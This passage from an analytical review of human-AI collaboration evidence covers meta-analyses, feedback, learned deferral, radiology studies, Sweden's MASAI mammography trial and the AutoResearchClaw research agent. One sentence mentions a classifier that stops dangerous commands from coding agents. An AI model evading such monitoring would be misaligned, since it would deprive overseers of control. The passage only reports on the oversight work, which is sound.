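The −0.23 compares the combinations with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, and in a third of the results that was the person. It therefore does not mean that full automation would have been better on average. Compared with the AI alone in every case, the combinations did slightly better, although the interval includes zero. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release about the study, reports that the teams did not surpass AI working alone, which is a stronger conclusion than this estimate supports.

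The result depends mostly on whether the person or the AI is better alone. The combination beat both when the person was better, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse by about half a standard deviation. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They describe experiments that used the same design for different tasks, each with an AI that was 73% accurate. People classified 81% of bird photographs correctly on their own and 90% with the AI. They identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. Adding a person to a strong AI can also hurt because the AI leaves few errors to correct and many right answers that the person might wrongly change.

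Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. But the results vary so much that an average is a poor guide to any one system. The human and AI together beat either one alone in 44% of the 315 decision results that measured accuracy, so an employer still has to test its own recruiters with its own system.

The evidence is also ageing, since the experiments end in June 2023 and few can have used systems like today's. In 65 of the 370 results, the researchers only simulated an AI. The average effect rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for papers from the first half of 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues see this as a possible sign of progress, perhaps because researchers had begun to design for complementarity, but the mix of tasks may also have changed.

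### Feedback and learning

In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. To do that well, the person must learn where the AI is reliable, but most of the experiments gave participants little chance to learn this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 studies. A typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any of their conditions.

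| Results | With feedback (95% interval) | Without feedback (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| With AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

These figures compare a human and AI together with whichever does better alone. They suggest that explanations harm people who can't check them and may help people who can. However, only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and no study tested feedback by giving it to only some participants. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. When they checked the possible confounders that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, one at a time, the direction of the effect stayed the same.

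In three studies with case-by-case data, participants moved towards a more accurate AI over time, but only when they had informative signals to learn from. A radiologist can get such signals from later test results, but a recruiter gets fewer because they see outcomes only for the candidates who were hired (selective labels).

### Dividing the work in advance

An AI can do some of the work itself instead of advising a person on every case. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance, and only the one on images gave the person and the AI separate cases.

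| Task | Division of work | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | The AI handles images on which it expects to be more confident than a person | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| Assessing physical therapy patients | Therapists comment on the data, and the AI makes the assessment | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| Summarising posts | The AI writes a draft, and a person edits it | 5.8 of 7 | 4.7 of 7 | 5.5 of 7 |

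The image experiment is an example of learned deferral. If the errors of the person and the AI were independent, a perfect division of the images between them would have reached about 92%, so the division used in the experiment achieved roughly half of the possible gain. Across the three experiments, the average effect is 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to support a conclusion either way.

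A larger argument for dividing cases comes from radiology. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested professional radiologists with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without patient information that the AI didn't have. The extra information improved their performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated the predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, then notices a shadow that is four times as common in patients who have it. The probability is now 80%. If the AI flags the scan because of the same shadow, the flag adds no information, but a radiologist who counts it as new evidence of the same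 strength will raise the probability to 94%. If the AI has instead found equally strong evidence that she missed, the correct probability is 94%, and a radiologist who gives the AI too little weight will stay closer to 80%. The two mistakes shift the estimate in opposite directions but on different scans, so they don't reliably cancel out.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital should send each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked, but they lost the benefit of it when they had to combine it with the AI's prediction.

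The experiment ran from January to May 2022, according to its registration, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023), so a current AI would probably take a larger share of the cases. The underweighting may be more lasting, since *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports the same tendency in a newer experiment on AI advice.

Someone also has to decide whether a person or the AI handles each case, and people do this badly without help. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) asked 611 people to predict how much water two fictional crops would need. Participants were given a simple rule for one crop and had to learn the other from experience. They could hand either prediction to an AI.

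When the AI was as good as possible on the easy crop but made systematic errors on the hard one, participants delegated the easy crop less often, even though the errors didn't affect it. Similarly, a recruiter who sees a system misread a few foreign diplomas may stop trusting it on routine applications, where it is better than she is. In the study, errors on the easy crop could instead make participants delegate the hard one more.

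### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested dividing work between AI and radiologists on real patients. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Lund University, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram in the AI group, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them.

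Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) published the latest results in January in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years after the last one. Counting them partly solves the problem of selective labels, because many missed cancers are diagnosed later.

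The rate of later cancer diagnoses was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay (2026). The researchers set out to show that the AI arrangement was not worse by more than a fixed margin, and they did. ecancer reports the difference as a 12% reduction, but the rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers, and chance could easily produce a gap of 11.

The evidence that screening itself improved is stronger. According to epocrates, sensitivity was significantly higher with AI than the 73.8% in the standard group, while specificity (the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared) was 98.5% in both. But finding slow-growing cancers that would never have caused symptoms also raises sensitivity, so the benefit to patients may be smaller than the increase in sensitivity implies. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*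 (2026) summarises earlier analyses of the trial, which found that with AI, radiologists did 44% less screen reading and screening detected 29% more cancers.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups of MASAI, so the trial did not test full automation. It is good evidence that a hospital can drop many second readings without harming patients. Testing whether the remaining radiologist improves on the AI would require a group in which the AI read some mammograms alone. The AI also both sorted and marked the mammograms, so the trial can't separate the effects of sorting and marking. The marks might have done some harm, as in the experiment where readers overlooked cancers that the AI had not marked.

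### Selective guidance for a research agent

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) included full automation in its comparison. The system takes a research idea through 23 stages, from literature search to citation checks, and produces a machine-learning paper. Liu, Qiu and colleagues ran it on ten topics with seven schedules of guidance. In "CoPilot" mode, guidance came mainly at six stages: selecting literature, forming hypotheses, designing the experiment, analysing the results, drafting the paper and the final quality check. They counted a paper as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

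| Mode | Where guidance arrived | Valid papers, of 10 | Average score of valid papers | Accepted, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Three fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| CoPilot | Six chosen stages | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | Boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Three early stages | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
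| Post-Experiment | Three late stages | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |

Liu and colleagues report acceptance rates of 87.5% for CoPilot and 25% for Full-Auto, but these rates exclude runs that produced no valid paper. The last column counts all ten topics. They conclude that guidance at a few important points works better than either full automation or approval at every step.

Guidance could help on topics like one that required the system to compare ways of estimating how well a model will perform on new data. In Full-Auto mode, all eight methods gave identical results, and the system wrote a paper that could not answer its research question. In CoPilot mode, the system received guidance to check that the methods gave different results, and its paper reported a real comparison.

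However, no people took part and the guidance came from scripts, so the experiment can't show whether a live researcher would have thought to ask for that check. The scores are also doubtful. For the topic above, the scores of 4 and 8 came from the system's own quality check at stage 20, one of the stages where CoPilot received guidance. If the other scores came from the same check, no outside judge rated any of these papers.

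The poor result for Step-by-Step is hard to explain. Every mode received the same guidance at the stages it covered, so Step-by-Step should have had the same guidance as CoPilot at the six stages, plus approvals at the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra approvals added noise. But the approvals came from a script, which can't become careless after 20 of them as a person might. The difference is only two accepted papers, which could be chance. It could also come from extra pauses in CoPilot mode, which the system triggered when it was uncertain. The number of interventions is also unclear, since the paper gives 6 for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step in one place, but 19 and 29 in another.

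In a separate test with more independent judging, two AI reviewers scored the code and experiments on 25 topics, and the researchers compared some of these scores with a human expert's. CoPilot scored 0.648, 9% higher than Full-Auto's 0.596. This difference is much smaller than the one in paper scores, although the test left out the writing.

Running the system more times can also replace some of the human guidance. When Liu and colleagues ran Full-Auto three times on each topic and kept the best paper, the average score rose to 5.62, slightly above Step-by-Step, but only three of the ten papers were accepted. A run costs $3 to $15, which is probably less than the cost of a researcher's time for 23 approvals.

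### As the AI becomes more accurate

In the two-option task, suppose the AI improves while the person stays at 70%, and their errors are independent. The last column gives the ratio of r to s she must exceed to improve on the AI.

| AI accuracy | Only the person right | Only the AI right | Perfect chooser | Required ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14% | 24% | 94% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 7% | 27% | 97% | 3.9 |
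| 95% | 3.5% | 28.5% | 98.5% | 8.1 |
| 99% | 0.7% | 29.7% | 99.7% | 42 |

The possible gain shrinks from 14 points to 0.7, while the number of right answers she could change to wrong ones grows. Anthropic's experiment with coding agents fits this pattern, since adding the human testers to its classifier would have stopped very few additional dangerous commands.

People may adapt to an AI by overriding it less often. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change.

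The fall in rejections could mean that radiologists learned how reliable the AI was, or that they stopped checking it carefully. Agreement rates can't distinguish the two without an independent diagnosis for each scan, and a few missed clots may not noticeably change overall mortality. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients were very different, at least one of these groups trusted the AI too much or too little.

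People can remain just as useful when the AI improves. The table assumes that the person is no better than usual on the cases the AI gets wrong. If the AI improves mainly on cases that people find hard, the person might be right on 90% of the cases it still gets wrong. Private information can also keep its value. For example, the traveller's assistant could become far better at comparing hotels and still have no information about her cousin.

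Improving the AI can even make the human and AI together perform worse, as happened in a user study that Nalisnick and colleagues mention. One possible reason is that an update changes which cases the AI gets wrong. For example, a recruiter who has learned that the old version misreads foreign diplomas may keep overriding the new version even though it reads them correctly.

### When the person defines the goal

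Comparing a person with full automation requires a standard that applies to both. Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments in which the person and the AI could each do the task alone, so their review doesn't cover work in which the person contributes by deciding what the task is.

The user who needed a hotel in Coimbra already had a preference, so an evaluator can score the assistant's guess against it. But suppose she wants help planning a holiday and hasn't decided whether to rest or to see as much as possible. Until she decides, neither plan is right. An evaluator could still score a plan the assistant made without her, but only by choosing the purpose of the holiday for her.

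Even in Full-Auto mode, AutoResearchClaw started with a research question, a dataset and a list of expected results that people had chosen. The experiment compares ways of carrying out a project, so it can't show whether the system would have chosen a question worth answering. Liu and colleagues recommend that people remain responsible for choosing the problem and for the final claims.

Some goals are harder to notice because they look like technical settings. For example, a screening programme must decide how many false alarms it will accept to find one more cancer. An AI can predict the consequences of each setting better than a radiologist, but accuracy figures can't determine how to weigh one woman's weeks of worry against another's earlier treatment.

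A recruiter could stretch this argument to defend any override. But if she states her goal, such as hiring a Portuguese speaker, before she sees the ranking, the system can apply it to all 200 applications. The firm can then compare her choices with the system's by the same standard.
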